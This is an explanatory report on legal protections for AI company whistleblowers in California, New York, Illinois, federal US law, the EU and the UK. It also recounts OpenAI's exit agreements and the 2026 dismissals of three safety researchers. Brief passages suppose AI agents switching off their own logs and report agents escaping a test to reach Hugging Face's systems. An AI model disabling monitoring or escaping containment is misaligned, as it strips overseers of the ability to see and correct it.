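To be protected, a report has to meet conditions on who makes it, who receives it, what evidence supports it and what it is about. Suppose a Larkfield researcher sends a state attorney general a memo showing that, starting in December, agents will launch training experiments without human approval. The researcher is an employee, the attorney general is a government authority, and the memo is good evidence. But no law requires a person to approve training experiments, so in many places the law would not protect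 the researcher because of the report's subject.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that many whistleblower laws focus on lawbreaking, although a company can create a clear risk without breaking any law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the law often lags far behind new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time the courts had decided, other sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those sites until 2005.

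Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, then misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a law that the company had broken, but an employee who was fired for warning the government beforehand could not count on winning a lawsuit.

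One reason to focus on lawbreaking is that a statute gives employees, employers and courts a fairly clear standard, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a research strategy is dangerous. As a compromise, some laws also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, as US law does for federal employees.

Even under that standard, the Larkfield researcher would have to explain what could go wrong. Bullock and Arnold expect the standard would probably not cover highly speculative future harms. A fear that unsupervised research will one day produce an uncontrollable system might fall into that category. The researcher would have a better case with evidence that agents had already switched off their own logs.

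### California's protection for AI safety staff

SB 53 protects only "covered employees" from retaliation, meaning those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Its internal reporting channel covers the same group, which probably excludes most of Larkfield's forty engineers.

A covered employee can report the same subjects that the internal channel accepts, including a danger that breaks no law, if it results from a catastrophic risk. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published by the legal research institute LawAI while SB 53 was still a bill, shows that the definition of catastrophic risk can leave out serious dangers. LawAI imagines tests in which a model gives extremely effective help with building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. Hundreds of people could die, but the final law, like the bill, lists only chemical, biological, radiological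 and nuclear weapons.

The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include the Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives the companies' summaries of internal risk. An employee who told the office that a summary was false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

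The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a danger or violation. An employee who meets all these conditions has strong protection. The developer may not use a contract or policy to stop the report, so it could not rely on a non-disclosure agreement.

In court, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The company can't suspend that order by appealing. If Larkfield dismissed someone in October, temporary relief could matter more than compensation after a long trial.

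The protection is broader than the rest of SB 53 in two respects. It applies to frontier developers of any revenue, so it could cover employees of a company too small to have to send the state risk summaries. It also covers danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, even one that used too little computing power to count as a frontier model.

Covered employees can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, and their reports are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports each year, starting in January 2027. These publications should be the first official indication of how many people use the law.

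### California's general law

Any employee in California can use an older statute, California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024). It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a federal, state or local rule. They can give that information to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate, or they can testify before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry.

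LawAI considers this the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies. Its main weakness is that it doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 has made that weakness less serious by creating new duties that a company can violate and expressly preserving other employees' right to report those violations under the older statute.

In June 2025, before SB 53 passed, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy might be risky but legal. SB 53 has since made that unlawful for large developers, so if Larkfield's framework promises that a person will approve every experiment, any of the forty engineers could report the company for breaking that promise. Without such a promise, most of them would have nothing unlawful to report.

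Larkfield has not yet removed human approval in July, so a court might also decide that a memo about its plans for December doesn't disclose a violation. Larkfield could also make the plan lawful by changing its framework first. The engineers have stronger protection if the company orders them to carry out an unlawful plan, because the statute separately protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation.

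The general statute in the California Labor Code also does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since plans can be trade secrets, Larkfield could argue that it dismissed an engineer for revealing one. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, which is another advantage for the safety staff it covers.

When no statute applies, a court may still find that firing an employee for making a report violated an established public policy. The result depends so much on the facts and the state that even a lawyer may struggle to predict it.

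### New York and Illinois

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as senators introduced it on 27 March 2025, would have protected employees, contractors, unpaid advisers involved in risk work, and corporate officers. They could have warned the developer or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of very large harm "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", so the protection would have covered warnings about lawful plans.

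Published accounts disagree about which amendment removed this section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendment that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) attributes it to an earlier amendment.

The bill texts show that MultiState is right. The section was already missing from print B, the version that the New York State Legislature passed in June 2025, so lawmakers must have dropped it between March and June of that year. Cooley seems to have combined two versions of the bill, because it gives the fines from print B but also employee protections that appear only in the version that senators introduced.

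According to MultiState, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, explained the change by saying his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

Section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, from retaliation for reporting an "activity, policy or practice" that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it's legal. A decision to remove human approval might count as a policy before it takes effect. Permitted recipients include supervisors, regulators, members of Congress and state legislators.

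Before going to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, and cases where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The second exception would help the researcher at Larkfield if their supervisor was one of the people who approved the plan. The RAISE bill, as introduced in the Senate, would not have required employees to warn the company first.

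Illinois also protects employees who report dangers that break no law. According to LawAI, the state's general whistleblower statute covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. They don't have to work in AI safety or prove that the company violated the state's new AI law. An ordinary engineer who reports a lawful plan may therefore be safer in New York or Illinois than in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

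### Federal law and what changes when a company lists its shares

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, and existing federal protection at AI companies mostly covers disclosures that concern investors. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes a hypothetical employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might escape from a test and reach Hugging Face's systems, and who warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover such dangers.

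The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. They can tell a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. They must reasonably believe that a violation has occurred or is under way. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the punishment.

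This Act mainly covers listed companies and companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. It therefore covers Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, but not yet OpenAI. The Supreme Court decided in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. California's legislators removed this group from SB 53.

Employees also have more to report once a company lists its shares, because it then has to make regular statements to investors. Suppose Larkfield lists its shares and writes in its annual report that people approve every training experiment. Once the December plan takes effect, an engineer could tell the SEC that this statement is misleading. If Larkfield had described the plan honestly, the engineer would have no fraud to report, however dangerous the plan was. Anthropic has told investors that it intends to automate research,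 so an employee who repeated this would not be exposing a fraud, but one who showed that the company had misdescribed the risks might be.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies. It offers larger remedies, including double back pay, and lets an employee sue without first complaining to the Department of Labor, which Sarbanes-Oxley requires. But the employee must have reported to the SEC.

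In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company dismissed him before he contacted the SEC. He could have used Sarbanes-Oxley because his employer had listed shares, but he had missed its deadline, which is now 180 days. Neither Act protects an employee of a private company who reports securities fraud only to a manager, though an employee in California could still use the state's general whistleblower law.

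Employees also worry about the agreements they have signed. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any financial reward for whistleblowing. But the rule does not help someone who wants to tell the SEC about a safety risk unrelated to securities law.

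The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a separate federal law, protects a person from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A Larkfield engineer could therefore show the December memo to a lawyer and ask whether it describes a violation. This immunity would probably not apply if the engineer sent the memo to a regulator knowing that the plan was lawful. It also covers only trade secret claims, so the company might still sue for breach of contract unless another law prevented it.

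### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive covers a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and former employees, if they learned of the breach through work.

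The Directive also suits undisclosed plans better than California's laws do. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating it. The Directive also protects people who reasonably suspect a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a law the Directive covers. That should help an employee who makes a reasonable mistake about whether the AI Act exempts internal research, which even specialists dispute.

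An employee can report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to the developer of an AI model. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets staff send follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

Someone in San Francisco could use the tool too, but doing so may not protect their job. California's general law covers violations of American federal, state and local rules, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. A California researcher who told only the AI Office about a breach of the EU's AI Act might not be covered by either law.

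The Directive protects people who go public in three main situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, and it hasn't taken appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to fear retaliation if they report to an authority, or to think that it is unlikely to deal with the breach, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence.

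An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. A Larkfield employee who reported the plan on 1 September and relied on the first of these conditions might have to wait until 1 December, the day the plan takes effect, or even until 1 March. They could speak sooner if they had good grounds to fear irreversible damage.

The Directive sets a minimum, and some countries go further. Ireland's law covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no one has broken a law. Human rights law can also protect employees. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a former employee of the accounting firm PwC, even though the tax arrangements he had exposed were lawful. Luxembourg's courts had fined him €1,000 for giving a journalist confidential tax documents. Because the judges weighed the public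 interest in the information against the harm from revealing it, an employee who reveals a secret AI plan can't be sure in advance how a court will rule.

In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is lawful. Workers can tell their employer, a lawyer or an official recipient, such as a regulator or Member of Parliament, if the matter falls within that recipient's remit. They can tell the press only under stricter conditions, and only if the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances. An agreement not to make a protected disclosure is void. The Act applies to staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

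### One plan, five recipients

Suppose a researcher at Larkfield learns that the company has removed human review from training that AI agents run. The researcher builds models and is not on the safety team. The table compares three situations. In each, we assume that the change has already taken effect and that the researcher's belief is reasonable. The European column applies the Directive's minimum rules. This is general information, not legal advice, and small differences in the facts could change the result.

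| The researcher tells | California, if the change is lawful | California, if it breaks Larkfield's safety framework | An EU state, if it breaches the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | No; a safety colleague might have protection if the danger was specific and catastrophic | Yes | Yes, most safely through the official internal channel |
| A regulator | No; a safety colleague could tell the attorney general or a federal authority about such a danger | Yes, if it is an American government agency | Yes, without telling Larkfield first |
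| A legislator | No; a safety colleague might argue that a member of Congress is a federal authority | Yes for testimony at a hearing; unclear for a private conversation | Usually only if national law adds legislators as recipients |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | Usually not, unless Larkfield appointed the evaluator to receive reports |
| A journalist | No | No | Only if the conditions for going public apply |

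In California, the researcher's safest course would depend on whether Larkfield promised human review in its framework. If it did, the researcher could go to a manager or a government agency, although Larkfield might still invoke the exception for trade secrets. If the framework never mentioned human review, the researcher might lose their job for telling their own manager and have no claim under either California statute.

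If Larkfield had listed its shares and told investors that people reviewed all training, federal law would protect an employee who reported suspected fraud to a member of Congress, even in a private conversation.

An outside evaluator might understand the danger better than any of the other recipients, but California law doesn't protect a researcher for telling one. A company can permit staff to talk to evaluators. Anthropic, for instance, encourages employees to share information with the outside evaluators it has admitted. An employee who stays within that permission isn't breaching confidentiality, but the company decides how far the permission extends and can withdraw it.

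Before the researcher decides whom to tell, an independent lawyer could check whether the plan breaks a law the researcher hasn't thought of. The lawyer could often contact an authority without naming the researcher.

### Should the law protect disclosures to outside experts?

The question became prominent when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought they "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock added that this didn't make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgement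 until more facts emerged.

Bullock did not give his reasons in that statement, but his institute's earlier work suggests some. LawAI warns that an overly broad law would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its employees, which would give companies less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A government office can have legal duties to keep a report secret, while a private group may have weak security or ties to a competitor.

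Congressman Greg Casar took the opposite view of the dismissals, writing that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". The three researchers told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. They also argue that their dismissal will make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That could happen even if no law protected the disclosure, because employees may not know exactly what the law protects.

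In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to create an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that employees should use this process first once it existed, but argued that until then employees should remain free to warn the public, as long as they avoided releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

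Bullock's concern about trade secrets is a good reason not to protect disclosures to every group that calls itself a safety organisation, but a weaker reason to deny protection for disclosures to an evaluator that meets security standards and has no commercial interest in the information. Legislators could approve such evaluators in advance and protect employees who show them only what the evaluators need to judge the risk.

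The case for excluding private groups also depends on employees having a government office they can safely tell. Most AI employees in California don't have one when a plan is lawful, because SB 53 covers so few of them. Bullock and Arnold support protecting employees who tell the government about serious dangers, even lawful ones. If legislators did this and the officials receiving the reports could understand them, employees would have much less need to go to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

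## What has happened to AI company employees who spoke out?

Several AI company employees who raised concerns have lost their jobs, and one risked most of his family's wealth to keep the right to criticise his former employer. Many others have signed open letters or given interviews with no known punishment. Most of the documented cases involve OpenAI, which denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

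### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Much of their pay came as profit participation units, a form of equity, and anyone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose even units that had already vested. OpenAI also controlled the yearly events at which people could sell their units, so former employees worried that the company would exclude them.

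Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. Tech Policy Press puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He mentioned on an internet forum that he had given it up, and in May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox.

Altman replied that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested equity. He said OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity units. He may have signed without reading every clause. Even if OpenAI never used that power, employees who feared it had a good reason to keep quiet.

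Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo no longer had to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise OpenAI. But OpenAI kept its confidentiality rules, so he still couldn't safely reveal an unannounced plan.

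In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required employees to waive any financial reward for whistleblowing and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. The SEC had previously fined Monolith Resources for requiring employees to waive such rewards. OpenAI said that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

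Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the complaint that August. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, he requested records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures and any SEC investigations. The SEC doesn't appear to have penalized OpenAI afterward. It often closes investigations without announcing them, so the apparent lack of a penalty doesn't mean that it found the agreements lawful.

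### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed the June 2024 open letter. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies and legislators have since adopted parts of them.

| Principle | What companies have done | What the law does |
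|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for doing so | OpenAI withdrew its terms; Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns | California stops frontier developers from using contracts to block protected reports, but not from restricting other criticism |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | OpenAI has an anonymous line, but its Compliance team decides what to escalate | California requires an anonymous internal channel for some safety staff; the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports |
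| Freedom to raise concerns with the public and these other recipients, while protecting trade secrets | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the evaluators it admits; OpenAI says it supports open discussion | US laws mainly protect reports to employers and governments |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No frontier developer appears to have promised this | The EU and UK protect some public disclosures; California's whistleblower statutes do not |

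The first principle was the easiest for companies to accept because it does not expose their secrets. The fourth matters most for undisclosed plans, and companies have the strongest reasons to resist it. An employee could wrongly conclude that the other channels had failed and publish a secret, which the company could not make confidential again.

The signatories didn't reveal a specific hidden danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the letter as part of a cycle also seen at other technology companies. Executives support a safety or ethics team at first, then lose enthusiasm and cut its funding. Some of its members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that safety is now everyone's job. Platformer cites Frances Haugen at Meta and Timnit Gebru at Google as earlier employees who came into conflict with their companies.

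### Dismissals before October 2026

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If his account is right, OpenAI was willing to dismiss someone for sharing even a rough planning date, although Aschenbrenner thought the date was already public.

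Aschenbrenner had also sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He said someone at the company told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI #8* that, if true, this looked like retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure.

In early 2026, there was also a dispute over why OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Tech Policy Press adds that she had also raised child-safety concerns and lost her job within weeks of objecting.

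The timing makes retaliation plausible in both cases but can't prove it. An employee who raises an important concern may also have broken a rule, and a company that wants to remove a critic can look for a rule to enforce. To tell these apart, an investigator would want to know whether the company had dismissed employees who did the same thing but had not criticised the company.

### What happened to Korbak, Wang and Balesni

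The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni also helped with that investigation and was trying to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

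In September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI then suspected a leak and looked for the source. Its security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

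Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the team found the employees had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI had invited Greenblatt and two other outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so at least some contact with him was part of the job.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October. A spokesperson said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, the researchers posted on X a letter they had written to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, along with their own accounts of what happened.

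Their accounts describe different grounds for each dismissal:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he is quoted as saying that "talking to METR" was his job.
- Balesni wrote that, in his exit call, OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies.
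- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. Emails from both accounts appeared together, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of The Information's article. They argue that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to designs that people can't monitor. They write that internal policies were still changing during the Hugging Face investigation and that they followed the norms that applied at the time.

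OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter. These included giving outside evaluators ongoing access and explaining clearly how staff may work with them.

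The company had good reason to worry about protecting its secrets. According to Free Press Journal, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company that can't trust its staff with technical secrets may also become less willing to give outside evaluators access.

Published accounts also differ on what the information was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while Free Press Journal refers to the internal designs of OpenAI's models. If the information concerned the design of Astra, it could have been both a valuable trade secret and evidence of a safety problem. OpenAI could then have had a legitimate reason to protect facts that safety researchers wanted to discuss with outside experts.

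Balesni's account doesn't settle whether he shared anything he shouldn't have, because he could have removed everything he considered sensitive and still left in something OpenAI wanted to protect. The disappearing messages don't settle it either. Security-conscious people often use them, and once the messages are gone, neither side can cite them as proof.

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules that each researcher broke. It may have a stronger case than it can publish without revealing the same secrets. It could still give the three researchers a confidential written explanation, but Korbak says he didn't get one.

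Based on the public facts, California law probably doesn't protect what they told outside researchers, because evaluators are not permitted recipients. SB 53 might protect them if they had also warned someone inside OpenAI about a specific catastrophic danger and could show that this warning contributed to their dismissal.

### Congress and the dismissals

Congressman Greg Casar was already pressing OpenAI about its security incidents. On 10 August 2026, he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. In a September press release, his office called OpenAI's reply insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs the members requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

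On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and the incidents, and asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A letter like this puts public pressure on a company, but OpenAI could decline to answer because it isn't a subpoena.

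The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar didn't mention these warnings.

If the report is accurate, these employees raised a specific concern with people who could have acted on it. Internal reporting is supposed to achieve this, but it still didn't prevent the attack. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack either, but it would have given OpenAI a better chance of noticing it in time.

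By early December, no one appeared to have sued over the October dismissals. California's subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry concern OpenAI's safety and security, not how it treated the three researchers. OpenAI has repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

### Resigning or signing a letter

Some employees object by leaving. NPR reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and that the researcher's warnings about AI then caught lawmakers' attention. In early 2026, in the same week as the news about OpenAI's safety executive, an OpenAI researcher resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She explained in a New York Times essay that she feared the advertising could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI had already announced the plans, so she could criticise them without revealing a secret.

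Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google to join METR, and both gave interviews in September 2026. People who make this move can explain what worries them about the industry, and can work on the problem without their old employer's approval for each project. But they normally still have a duty to keep that employer's secrets. If a Larkfield engineer joined METR in October, she could say in an interview that letting agents run experiments without human approval was dangerous, but she couldn't safely tell anyone, even her new colleagues, that Larkfield was going to do it in December.

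She could still help METR in other ways. Someone who has worked at a frontier developer knows in general how training teams operate, which records they usually keep and what a vague answer might leave out. That knowledge could help an evaluator ask better questions, although an engineer who knew about the December plan might find it hard to suggest questions about human approval without revealing the plan.

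The July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development let employees speak out without resigning. Of its more than 1,300 signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. The signatories were asking for a general policy, so staff at rival companies could sign the same letter without exchanging confidential information.

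The number of signers probably gave them some protection as well, since a company can replace three researchers much more easily than 394 employees. For the same reason, the letter was a poor way to expose a particular plan. Only forty engineers at Larkfield know about December, and if they all signed a letter about it, they would reveal both the secret and who had known it.

| Way of speaking | What it can reveal without breaching confidentiality | What it would usually have to leave out |
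|---|---|---|
| Resignation and interviews | Personal reasons, opinions and public facts | The company's unannounced plans |
| Moving to an evaluator | General experience of how AI companies work | Secrets from the previous job |
| Open letter | A shared demand, and how many people support it | Evidence about one company |
| Authorised talks with an evaluator | Whatever the company permits | Anything outside that permission |

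### Do dismissals silence other employees?

Wang wrote that OpenAI had sent its remaining staff a clear message that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. She has an interest in the dispute, but her prediction is plausible because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid many more kinds of conversation than OpenAI intended to forbid.

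A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, supports part of this argument. According to Tech Policy Press, the report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting problems even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know that. Uncertainty about the grounds for a dismissal could have a similar effect, but the report doesn't measure what happened at OpenAI.

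Employees have also spoken up after earlier dismissals. The "Right to Warn" letter came out about two months after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, although the signatories still at the company signed anonymously. In October 2026, The Information again reported what Altman had told employees, so someone was apparently still willing to talk to a reporter.

A dismissal might therefore change how employees speak out more than it silences them. An employee who is afraid to discuss a problem openly with METR might leak it anonymously to a journalist instead. That would be worse for OpenAI, because an evaluator can keep technical details private and ask follow-up questions, while an anonymous leak may reach competitors before anyone checks it.

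Departures are also hard to interpret. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Some may have felt unable to influence the company, while others may have found better jobs. Each departure removed a potential internal critic, even if that person felt free to speak afterward.

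No published survey appears to measure how many AI company employees have kept quiet for fear of retaliation. Field and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, but they asked researchers what they expected from automation, so the results don't show how common this silence is. A useful survey would record whether a random sample of staff had a safety concern, whether they raised it, whom they told and what happened afterwards. It would have to be anonymous and run by someone outside the companies.

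The survey would also need to be fairly large. Suppose that 30% of staff say before a dismissal that they are willing to raise concerns with an approved outside evaluator, and 20% say so afterwards. With separate samples of 100 people, the margin of error on that ten-point fall would be about 12 points, so the fall could be due to chance. With 300 people in each sample, the margin would be about seven points, and the survey could detect the change. It still couldn't prove that the dismissal caused the fall, because other news might have affected the answers.

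The known cases show that speaking out is sometimes followed by dismissal, but not how risky it is, because there are no figures for how many employees raise concerns and what happens to them. Reporters rarely hear about concerns that had no serious consequences for the employee, and they hear even less from employees who decided to say nothing.

### Help for insiders

Employees can get help with this decision. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the "Right to Warn" group for free. AIWI can help insiders find experienced whistleblower lawyers, and its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. A Larkfield engineer could ask, for instance, how an AI company would normally test its monitors before letting agents run experiments unsupervised. The answer might show that the December plan was less dangerous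 than she thought, or give her a more specific concern to report.

Psst, another nonprofit, offers an encrypted online safe where technology workers can leave information for its lawyers. The lawyers can look for other people with similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This could be particularly useful when several employees each know part of a plan, but it would help less with a secret that only four people know.

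Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but that doesn't help when an employer asks to see an unlocked phone. At OpenAI, the reported case against the three researchers included the use of disappearing messages. Copying company documents could also leave a trail in the company's access records, even if the employee later encrypts the copies. It is usually safer to talk to an independent lawyer before collecting evidence, and to use a personal device that the employer doesn't manage.

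Tech Policy Press points out that many AI company employees hold much of their wealth in shares they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. Free legal advice can help an employee who speaks out avoid an unlawful disclosure, but it doesn't replace a lost salary or make those shares easier to sell.

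## Does whistleblowing work, and what would the proposed US federal law change?

Employees have exposed a substantial share of known corporate frauds, and they often lost their jobs for it. Companies whose staff report more problems internally tend to face fewer lawsuits later. But nearly all of this evidence concerns conduct that had already broken a law or a company rule, so it applies only partly to a plan that is dangerous but lawful. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would protect some reports of dangers that break no law, but an employee who reported a plan like Larkfield's could lose a claim because of a few words in the bill.

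### Who exposes corporate fraud?

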